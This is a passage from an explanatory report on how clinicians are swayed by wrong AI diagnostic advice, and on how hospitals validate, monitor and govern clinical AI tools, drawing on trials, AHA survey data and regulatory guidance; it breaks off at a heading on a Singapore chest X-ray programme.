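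The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so there was no unaided score for comparison, and correct suggestions may have lifted the 80% above what the inexperienced group could have managed alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a smaller study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have looked elsewhere because the AI had not flagged these cancers. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with cases the AI got wrong.

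Clinicians may be misled as easily by a colleague as by AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Automation bias may therefore result more from a general tendency to take advice when unsure than from a special trust in machines.

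Clinicians who know the subject well seem less likely to be misled by bad AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report included an AI estimate of the chance of cancer, which either matched the experts' opinion or was deliberately far off. Junior residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases with a good estimate and 45% with a bad one. For senior residents, the figures were 91% and 89%.

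The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The seniors' median rating was 5 for good estimates and 1 for bad ones, whereas the juniors' medians were 4 and 3. The group with better-calibrated trust made better decisions, but this does not show that the calibration caused the better decisions. A resident who knows more about breast cancer will doubt a bad estimate and choose the right next step, but could choose the right step even without doubting the estimate. If that is the explanation, telling juniors to be more sceptical would make them reject more advice without helping them decide which advice to reject.

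The seniors may also have been resilient partly because the errors were easy to spot. The bad estimates differed from the good ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read a written description of each scan instead of interpreting images. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had to grade the images themselves, and they were misled more often than not.

### Training and nudges

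Another possible protection is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and run from June to August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, but for one group the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to read the recommendations.

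Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

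These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the harm was confined to those three, physicians' scores on them must have fallen by about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never opened the recommendations, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger.

Bad AI advice still affected these physicians' decisions after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done much worse, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between good and bad advice, as in the mammography experiment.

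The same researchers then tried warning physicians as they read the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to read six recommendations from GPT-5.1 with or without two prompts, which they call nudges. One nudge was a reminder of how accurate the model had been on standard medical tests. The other was a rating and a coloured light for the recommendation being read. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors.

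According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's colour depended on how three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below GPT-5.1's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, though the true effect could be very small. The total score does not show whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more correct advice or both. Everyone in the treatment group received both nudges, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the general reminder from that of the light.

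The light is more than an ordinary nudge because it gives the physician a second opinion from other models. The errors in the trial may also have been easy to detect, because the researchers planted them and the rating models didn't have to catch their own mistakes. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own, it may well assign it high confidence, and the other models may make the same mistake if they learned from similar material. A green light would then make matters worse. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with errors the model made unprompted to find out whether this happens.

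Both models are now out of date. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. A newer model would affect how often errors arise in practice and what they look like, but it might not change how physicians respond to a planted error.

### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

Clinicians can notice that advice looks doubtful and still follow it. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the 68 participants rated their trust in each recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After adjustment for other factors, trust was about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. Participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations but rejected only 50% of the wrong ones.

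Overall, 66% of their decisions were right. Accepting everything would have given 48%, since 11 of the 21 recommendations in each series were wrong, so their judgement did add something. But they learned after every case whether the AI had been right and lost 10 points for each wrong choice, and they still accepted wrong advice half the time. (Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, but leaving them out changes both rates by less than four percentage points.)

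The averages do not show that people knowingly accepted advice they distrusted, because those who gave low ratings may have been mostly the ones who rejected the advice. Most participants were nurses, who might not normally be expected to make these diagnoses alone, and nobody checked participants' reported qualifications.

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the software may have followed it or may have reached that diagnosis independently, so some apparent automation bias would occur even without the software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to separate the two. They asked 13 Spanish family doctors to conduct 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant that ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version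 of it listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor could see the suggestions in only about half of them.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 56% of doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 39% matched it if they could not. Taken at face value, about seven in ten of the matches made when doctors could see the suggestion would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but it is uncertain. The odds ratio was 2.08, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 5.19, so seeing the suggestion may have greatly increased the odds of repeating the assistant's mistake or even slightly reduced them.

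On average, the assistant helped. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The comparison somewhat favours the assistant, because doctors working without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

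The 39% is a reason for caution about the other experiments. An experiment in which every group receives the advice cannot show how many of the wrong answers the advice caused. The percentage will be lower for easier cases, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Doctors can also make worse decisions when they fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 attending and resident physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little from the model. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or never asked the right question. Cusacovich and colleagues cite newer research in which the gains seem to depend on training or on a structured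 way of working with the model.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions is mixed. Nineteen of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues tested explanations. Of the 13 that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained advice.

Explanations also had mixed effects on trust. They raised trust or similar attitudes in four studies and lowered them in three, while three found no difference. A fall in trust can be desirable, and in some of these studies clinicians lost trust when they saw the reasoning behind wrong advice. But in three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore improve the first rate, worsen the second, or do both.

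In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in an unusually large experiment. They showed photographs of skin conditions to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, a set of similar photographs or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that could process images.

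Members of the public had to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The table shows how their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer.

| Change in the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It did better overall than the plain answer because the AI was right in ten of every twelve cases. On these figures, it would lose that advantage if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. An average improvement can therefore hide a larger loss on the cases where the AI is wrong.

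The doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses, and the written explanations did not mislead them in the same way. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, attributes their resilience to clinical experience, and notes that medical students deferred more to wrong advice on the same task. That is plausible, but the doctors' low accuracy without the AI could also explain the result. Their first diagnosis was then right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. An easier set of cases would have tested their resilience better.

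When the AI was wrong, even doctors did worse if they had seen its answer before forming their own. Columbia DBMI reports that deference was particularly strong when a written explanation came first. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion before the software shows its answer, but this would take extra time on every case, including the many where the software is right.

Explanations may help most when they are quick to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram and see whether anything is there. Checking a paragraph that argues for a rare disease takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly. Sánchez also warns that many explanations are approximations that software computes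 after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same answer. A radiologist who finds the reasons convincing may still know little about how the model reached its result.

### How far do the experiments apply to real care?

An obvious objection to this research is that the advice was wrong more often than any hospital would knowingly accept from a diagnostic tool. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, Qazi and colleagues altered half of the recommendations in one group, and just over half of the recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment were wrong.

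The experiments also lacked many of the safeguards of ordinary care. A doctor in a clinic can order another test, ask a colleague, examine the patient again or wait a day. In many breast-screening programmes, a second radiologist reads every mammogram. Clinicians who receive alerts during live care also have the patient in front of them, and a mistake has consequences. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI.

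Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, go further and argue that trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. The two-by-two table is a simplification. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care clinicians who accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting on it. A doctor who rejects a suggested diagnosis but orders a useful test because of it has also benefited in a way the table would not show.

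These objections are good reasons not to treat the experimental results as estimates of harm to patients. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the wrong advice they received, which amounted to 262 of every 1,000 decisions. If the tool had been wrong in only 1 of every 100 cases, accepting half of its wrong advice would have affected 5 of every 1,000 decisions. Ordinary safeguards would catch some of those mistakes, and clinicians would have made some of them without the tool.

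It is less clear that the experiments exaggerate the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept. Low stakes and the lack of colleagues probably increase that share, but frequent errors should make participants more suspicious, especially when they learn after each case whether the AI was right. Clinicians who use a tool that is nearly always right get no such warning, so they could be easier to mislead when it fails.

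### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Shah, the more careful of the two invented doctors, rejects 90% of wrong advice and 15% of correct advice. With software that is right 80% of the time, Shah rejects 30 answers in 100 cases, and 18 of those rejections are justified. Suppose the hospital replaces it with software that is right 99% of the time, and Shah's two rates stay the same. In 1,000 cases, Shah will reject 9 of the 10 wrong answers but also about 149 of the 990 right ones, so about 6% of the rejections are justified. Shah makes about 150 mistakes, compared with 10 for the software alone.

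Shah's sensible response is to override the software much less often. To do better than the software while still catching nine of its ten errors, Shah would have to reject fewer than nine of its 990 correct answers, or less than 1%. Few people can tell good advice from bad that precisely. This arithmetic underlies an argument in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI working together.

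The new software also gives Shah less practice at spotting errors. In 20 cases a week, the old software made about four errors, while the new one makes about one error every five weeks. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. If Shah's diagnostic skills also fade after long use of AI, the remaining errors will be even harder to catch.

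Those errors are also likely to be more convincing if better models stop making the obvious mistakes first. A very good model may fail on the same cases that doctors get wrong, as happened in many of the simulated Spanish consultations. A confidence score may not help in these cases. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, showing clinicians the AI's level of certainty improved diagnosis overall, but they did worse when that certainty was high.

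Patients may still be better off with the more accurate software, even if Shah catches a smaller share of its errors. With the old version, Shah caught 90% of the errors and let 20 through per 1,000 cases. If Shah learns to accept nearly all of the new version's advice and catches only half of its errors, five will get through per 1,000 cases.

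## What does hospital oversight of AI consist of, and how common is it?

Much of organisational oversight consists of assigning somebody to check the software's answers, both before and after launch. A doctor who meets one software error about every five weeks might not notice for months if the error rate doubled. A hospital with 50 such doctors would have about ten errors a week to count, so it could spot a doubling within a fortnight, provided that somebody was checking.

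### One alert from request to withdrawal

Nurses at a hypothetical 300-bed hospital want earlier warning that patients on the wards are getting worse. A vendor offers software that checks each patient's record hourly and estimates the chance that the patient will need the hospital's emergency team within 12 hours. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the nurse gets an alert. The figures are also invented, but most of the steps come from recommendations that *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) collected from published frameworks.

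The head of nursing sends a request to the hospital's AI committee, whose members should include clinicians, data scientists, legal and ethical experts, and patients. The committee first has to find out whether an alert would solve the nurses' problem. Suppose the hospital had 50 late calls to the emergency team last year, and in 35 of them the nurse had already seen the danger but could not reach a doctor. The software could have helped in at most the other 15, and the hospital might do more good by spending the money on another night doctor.

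If the committee goes ahead, it next reviews the risks, mostly from the vendor's documents. The reviewers ask who could be harmed if the software is wrong, and what it predicts, because developers often train a model on a convenient substitute for what they care about. Hussein and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their medical need, and so rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have exposed the fault. The ward alert could have a similar fault if its developers trained it on past emergency calls, because a patient who deteriorated without the nurse calling would look like one who had been well.

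Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, does not answer these questions. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. The search will have missed studies that do not name the product, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the finding that few devices have been tested in these ways.

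The hospital's analysts then validate the tool locally by running it on the past year's records and comparing its estimates with what happened to the patients. They do this to catch tools that worked where they were developed but fail at this hospital. Hussein and colleagues give an example from a public collection of chest X-rays, in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on those images may recognise the tube instead of the collapse, and would then be least useful for patients who have not yet been treated. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of why local validation matters.

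The analysts also compare groups of patients, but small numbers make this difficult. Suppose 180 patients need the emergency team every two months, and 18 of them belong to a minority group. If the software flags 60% of those 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 83%, so the analysts could not tell a fair tool from a badly biased one. A full year of records would narrow the interval to roughly 51% to 69%. A hospital a tenth of the size would have only about 11 such patients in a year, too few to do a useful check alone.

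### Shadow mode and the threshold

A tool can seem more accurate on old records than it would be in use. For example, a blood pressure that a nurse took at 2 pm may not have reached the computer until 4 pm, but the old record shows it at 2 pm. The hospital therefore runs the software in shadow mode, on live patients but without showing anyone the alerts. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for patients recovering from abdominal surgery, lists what this silent phase can test, including whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would receive and how accurate the predictions are on live cases.

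The imaginary hospital does this for 60 days, during which 180 patients need the emergency team. The analysts work out what would have happened at three thresholds, assuming one alert per patient.

| Threshold | Alerts per day | Patients flagged in advance | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 135 of 180 (75%) | 11% |
| Middle | 7.5 | 108 of 180 (60%) | 24% |
| High | 3 | 72 of 180 (40%) | 40% |

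With the low threshold, staff would answer about nine alerts for each patient in real trouble. The high threshold would spare them most of that work but miss 108 of the 180 patients. The choice depends on how many nurses are on duty and what else they would be doing, so the vendor cannot make it for the hospital, and ward staff should have a large say. The committee picks the middle threshold. The analysts also read the notes of the 108 patients flagged at that setting and find that in 28 cases the nurse had already asked a doctor to come. Staff would have learned something new only from the alerts for the other 80, fewer than one in five of the 450 alerts.

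### Training, launch and monitoring

Before launch, nurse educators teach ward staff what the analysts found. About three in four alerts will be false, and four in ten patients who need the emergency team will get no alert, so staff should still check a patient who looks unwell when no alert appears. Hussein and colleagues recommend such training to prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance, though whether it changes what clinicians do is a separate question. The hospital then starts with two wards, and the committee names a doctor who can switch the alert off at any hour without calling a meeting.

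After launch, an analyst monitors the tool for drift and reports to the committee every month. Drift is a decline in performance that can happen even if nobody changes the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of clinical AI, lists causes such as changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and the codes staff use to record diagnoses. It recommends tracking the tool's accuracy overall and in subgroups, along with missing data and how often clinicians override the advice. Some faults are easy to see. For example, if alerts fall overnight from seven or eight a day to one, the most likely cause is a broken data feed.

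Slower changes are harder to interpret, because an alert that helps staff prevent an emergency looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose the next 60 days bring the same 180 patients at risk and the same 450 alerts, and nurses respond so well to the 108 correct ones that 36 of those patients never need the emergency team. The records will show 72 correct alerts instead of 108. The share of correct alerts will appear to fall from 24% to 16%, and the share of emergencies flagged in advance from 60% to 50%, although the software is performing as well as before. An analyst who saw only these figures might recommend switching off an alert that had helped nurses prevent 36 emergencies. To avoid this mistake, somebody has to read a sample of patients' notes and judge whether the flagged patients were really in danger.

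Monthly averages will also miss some problems that a nurse would notice. If the software never flags patients who have just come from the operating theatre, perhaps because their readings are in a different system, nurses on the surgical ward may be the first to notice. They need an easy way to report the problem and someone whose job is to investigate it. One consultant at the Brisbane hospital knew of no such reporting route before the launch of its chest CT tool. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes assigning responsibility for investigating incidents, telling patients about them and offering redress. The paper makes clear that the law does not already impose every duty it proposes.

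*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* assigns the validation of software updates to developers, and local evaluation, monitoring and incident response to healthcare organisations. A hospital still has reason to test a new version itself, because the vendor's tests do not use that hospital's patients or alert threshold. It can run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one for a few weeks. If the new version gives all patients slightly higher scores, the old threshold will produce far more alerts, even though the software may be no worse at ranking patients by risk.

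The last step is withdrawal, and the committee should decide in advance what would trigger it, such as two consecutive months in which reviewers of patients' notes confirm fewer than 15% of alerts as correct. Without an agreed limit, committees tend to delay withdrawing a tool that performs poorly. The hospital also needs a plan for the wards afterwards, because nurses who have relied on the alert for two years may have stopped making some of the checks it replaced.

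### How many US hospitals do this?

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body that surveys US hospitals about their technology every year. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey. They found that 81% of the hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI, which writes text such as draft notes, and 69% used predictive AI, which includes risk alerts.

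Richwine and colleagues cover adoption but not testing, so the most recent figures on testing come from the 2024 survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports them for hospitals that used predictive AI. The table shows the share of those hospitals that had used data from their own hospital or health system to carry out each check on all or most of their predictive models.

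| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Hospital size matters less than belonging to a hospital system. The smallest and largest hospitals differ by 9 to 12 percentage points, while independent hospitals trail system members by 24 to 35. Differences in money and staff probably explain part of this second gap, since a system can employ one team of analysts for 20 hospitals. Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all (37%, against 86% of system members).

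The wording of the survey may exaggerate the gap between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals. A hospital could count a test on data from anywhere in its health system, whereas an independent hospital has only its own patients to test on. A health system that validated an alert at its main teaching hospital could therefore report it as tested at all its small rural hospitals, even though that test would not show how many alerts are false on a rural ward where few patients are seriously ill.

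Hospital oversight seems to be improving. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The share that had tested at least a few models for accuracy hardly changed, from 80% to 82%, so most of the improvement came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more.

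Hospitals tend to do all the checks or none. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 responses with a slightly broader definition of predictive AI, which lowered the shares to 66% for accuracy and 53% each for bias and monitoring. With that definition, 47% of hospitals did all three checks for most of their models, and 33% did none of them for most. In the second group, 28% had already connected generative AI to their patient records.

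All these figures rely on one person's answers for each hospital, usually the chief information officer's. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. Very few said it had tested none. About half of hospitals responded. The researchers adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with better oversight were more likely to respond. The AHA also did not ask how good the tests were, so a hospital that spent six months testing a model in shadow mode could give the same answer as one that looked over a vendor's spreadsheet of local results.

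The testing questions also covered only predictive models, while generative AI has spread much faster. Everson and colleagues found that 32% of hospitals had generative AI connected to their records in 2024, and the comparable figure in the 2025 survey was 61%. The imaginary hospital would need to adapt its steps for these tools, because a draft note has no threshold to set. Ko (2026) suggests controls such as limiting the tool's tasks, tracing its statements to a source, recording the version in use, and having a person check the output before it enters the record. No national survey cited here shows how many hospitals use these controls.

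### Who is in charge, and with what money?

When the AHA asked in 2024 who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 66% of hospitals using them named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. Shared accountability could also mean that each group assumes another is doing the work, and the survey cannot show which is happening.

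Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a 2025 survey of members of the Healthcare Financial Management Association in which 70% had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024. Only half thought they had enough resources to introduce AI tools, so some organisations may have a policy but no means of carrying it out. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports on a survey of 25 health-system executives by KLAS Research and a centre at the hospital group UPMC. In that survey, 92% said they evaluated outside vendors' tools before use, but only 11 executives had somewhere to test them. Some found validation difficult because the AI was built into a larger product and they could not run it separately on their own data.

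Figures on spending are weaker. Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* reports that hospitals planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, with 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Only 22% of respondents said they could produce a complete record of their AI use for a regulator or insurer within 30 days. These figures come from a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm. Its press release, *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, promotes its own 200-page guide to AI governance, so the firm has an interest in finding that hospitals do too little. Hospitals may also disagree about what belongs in an "IT quality or safety" budget. The 4.2% figure is therefore unreliable, although the gap between large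 and small hospitals fits the AHA data.

### Do clinicians keep a role after launch?

A hospital can monitor an AI tool for years without consulting the clinicians who use it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The article does not name the review, so the claim is hard to check.

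The finding is too weak to support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. Researchers often write up a tool before or soon after its launch, and may not mention the hospital's existing system for reporting all kinds of safety problems. Twelve studies are also far too few to show what hospitals in general do. Still, the advice given to developers and hospitals has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision support, and found none that suggested involving clinicians in monitoring a tool after launch.

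*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of 19 governance frameworks, found that 16 called for monitoring AI tools. There is much less guidance on which statistics a hospital should track, or how large a change should cause alarm. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* identified 39 sources on the subject, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it included little about specific measures or statistical methods. The lack of guidance may be one reason why hospitals that test a tool for accuracy before launch do not always monitor it afterwards.

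### A scale for hospitals to measure themselves

Hussein and colleagues turned the recommendations they had collected into a five-level scale, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). It covers seven areas: organisational structure, defining the clinical problem, judging outside products, developing algorithms, validation, deployment and monitoring.

| Level | Typical practice |
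|---|---|
| 1. Initial | No AI committee; the hospital relies on vendors' claims and waits for users to report problems |
| 2. Defined | A basic committee, structured testing and regular performance reviews |
| 3. Established | Independent validation with checks for bias; monitoring with set limits for stepping in |
| 4. Advanced | An executive in charge of AI, in-house development, automated real-time monitoring |
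| 5. Leading | Research centres that develop new methods and set standards for others |

A hospital's weakest area determines its level. To reach Level 3, it needs a named body with the power to decide, documented validation that compares groups of patients, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. The imaginary hospital would meet these requirements. If its analyst left and nobody took over the monthly reports, it would drop to Level 2, however good its committee and validation were. The rule makes sense for safety because even good validation before launch doesn't protect against a data feed that breaks a year later.

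The AHA data suggest that many hospitals would fall short of Level 3. Only 47% of those using predictive AI tested most of their models for both accuracy and bias and also monitored them, and some of these hospitals probably don't meet the level's other requirements. Hussein and colleagues are less clear about how much this matters. They call Level 2 the ideal minimum for a system that has AI in use, but a worked example in their paper links "production deployment" to Level 3. A small hospital at Level 2 could reasonably conclude either that it can keep using AI or that it should stop.

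The scale is also a summary of expert advice, and Hussein and colleagues did not test whether patients are safer at Level 4 hospitals than at Level 2 ones. The higher levels describe large academic centres with research teams and in-house developers. A community hospital that buys a single well-tested alert may not need such staff. The scale's main practical use is probably to show a hospital which area to work on next.

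### What outside bodies require or advise

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary joint guidance on AI in September 2025. Hussein and colleagues summarise it as calling for teams from several disciplines, oversight in proportion to risk, openness with patients and continuous monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an American Medical Association issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

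The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, which leaves out some decision support. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises a clinician is exempt if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can check the reasons will catch the errors, but the experiments on explanations give only mixed support for that. For software that does need FDA review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which developers submit a plan for future changes with the original product. This could make updates more predictable for hospitals.

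A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers the software that holds patients' records. Conteh and colleagues explain that it requires transparency about predictive decision support, which should help a committee reviewing a vendor's alert. In December 2025, however, the government proposed removing these AI disclosures, so hospitals would be wise to require the same disclosures in their contracts. Conteh and colleagues also found that no single US body is responsible for a tool from approval through to use, and that surveillance after approval is one of the main gaps.

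The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. AI counts as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. In England, the health-service standard DCB0160 already requires organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. The UK's medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

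### Oversight that loosens in stages

An organisation can hand over control to an AI tool gradually, although most of this advice treats launch as a single event. For example, a clinic could try software that prescribes creams for mild skin complaints itself instead of only supporting a doctor's decision. A doctor could approve every prescription for the first 200 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 1,000th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

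The early stages can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If the doctor found no mistakes in the first 200 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. After 1,000 without a mistake, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. Both calculations assume the doctor catches every error, which becomes less likely after a long run of correct prescriptions.

Such limits may be acceptable for skin creams, where most mistakes would do little harm, but could be too loose for blood thinners. The weekly sample also needs to be large enough to detect later drift. If the reviewer checks 20 prescriptions a week, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% would increase the average from one error every five weeks to one a week, and the reviewer might need a month or more to be sure that anything had changed.

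## Does oversight change how far clinicians trust and use AI?

A nurse at the clinic with the skin-cream software may trust it more after learning that a doctor approves each of its first 200 prescriptions. The nurse might be impressed that the doctor has found no mistakes, or just relieved that somebody is checking. Relief alone is not evidence of how good the software is.

In interviews and surveys, clinicians often say that oversight makes them more willing to use AI. Few studies have tested whether it does, and some kinds of oversight could raise trust in a poor tool as easily as in a good one.

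### Five ways oversight could affect trust

| What the organisation does | What should follow if this matters |
|---|---|
| Supplies evidence, by testing the tool and telling clinicians the results | Trust rises in a good tool and falls in a poor one |
| Vouches for the tool | Trust rises in either, most among staff who cannot judge the tool themselves |
| Provides a safety net, by having someone else check the result | Clinicians act on the tool more readily without thinking it more accurate, and stop if the checks end |
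| Settles who is responsible for errors | Clinicians judge advice more on its merits and less by what would protect them |
| Answers complaints about the tool | Trust recovers after an error that somebody fixes or explains, with little effect at launch |

Studies of oversight need to separate the effect of giving clinicians evidence about a tool from the effect of vouching for it. At the invented Hospital B, radiologists should trust the clot detector's flags less if the committee tells them that only 27% are correct, but they may trust the flags more if it tells them only that it has approved the detector. Both messages would raise trust in an excellent detector, so researchers who studied only excellent tools could not tell which message had worked.

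The effect of deciding who is responsible depends on the rule. If a hospital disciplines anyone who overrides the detector, clinicians will agree with it more often, including when it raises a false alarm.

### A chest X-ray program in Singapore

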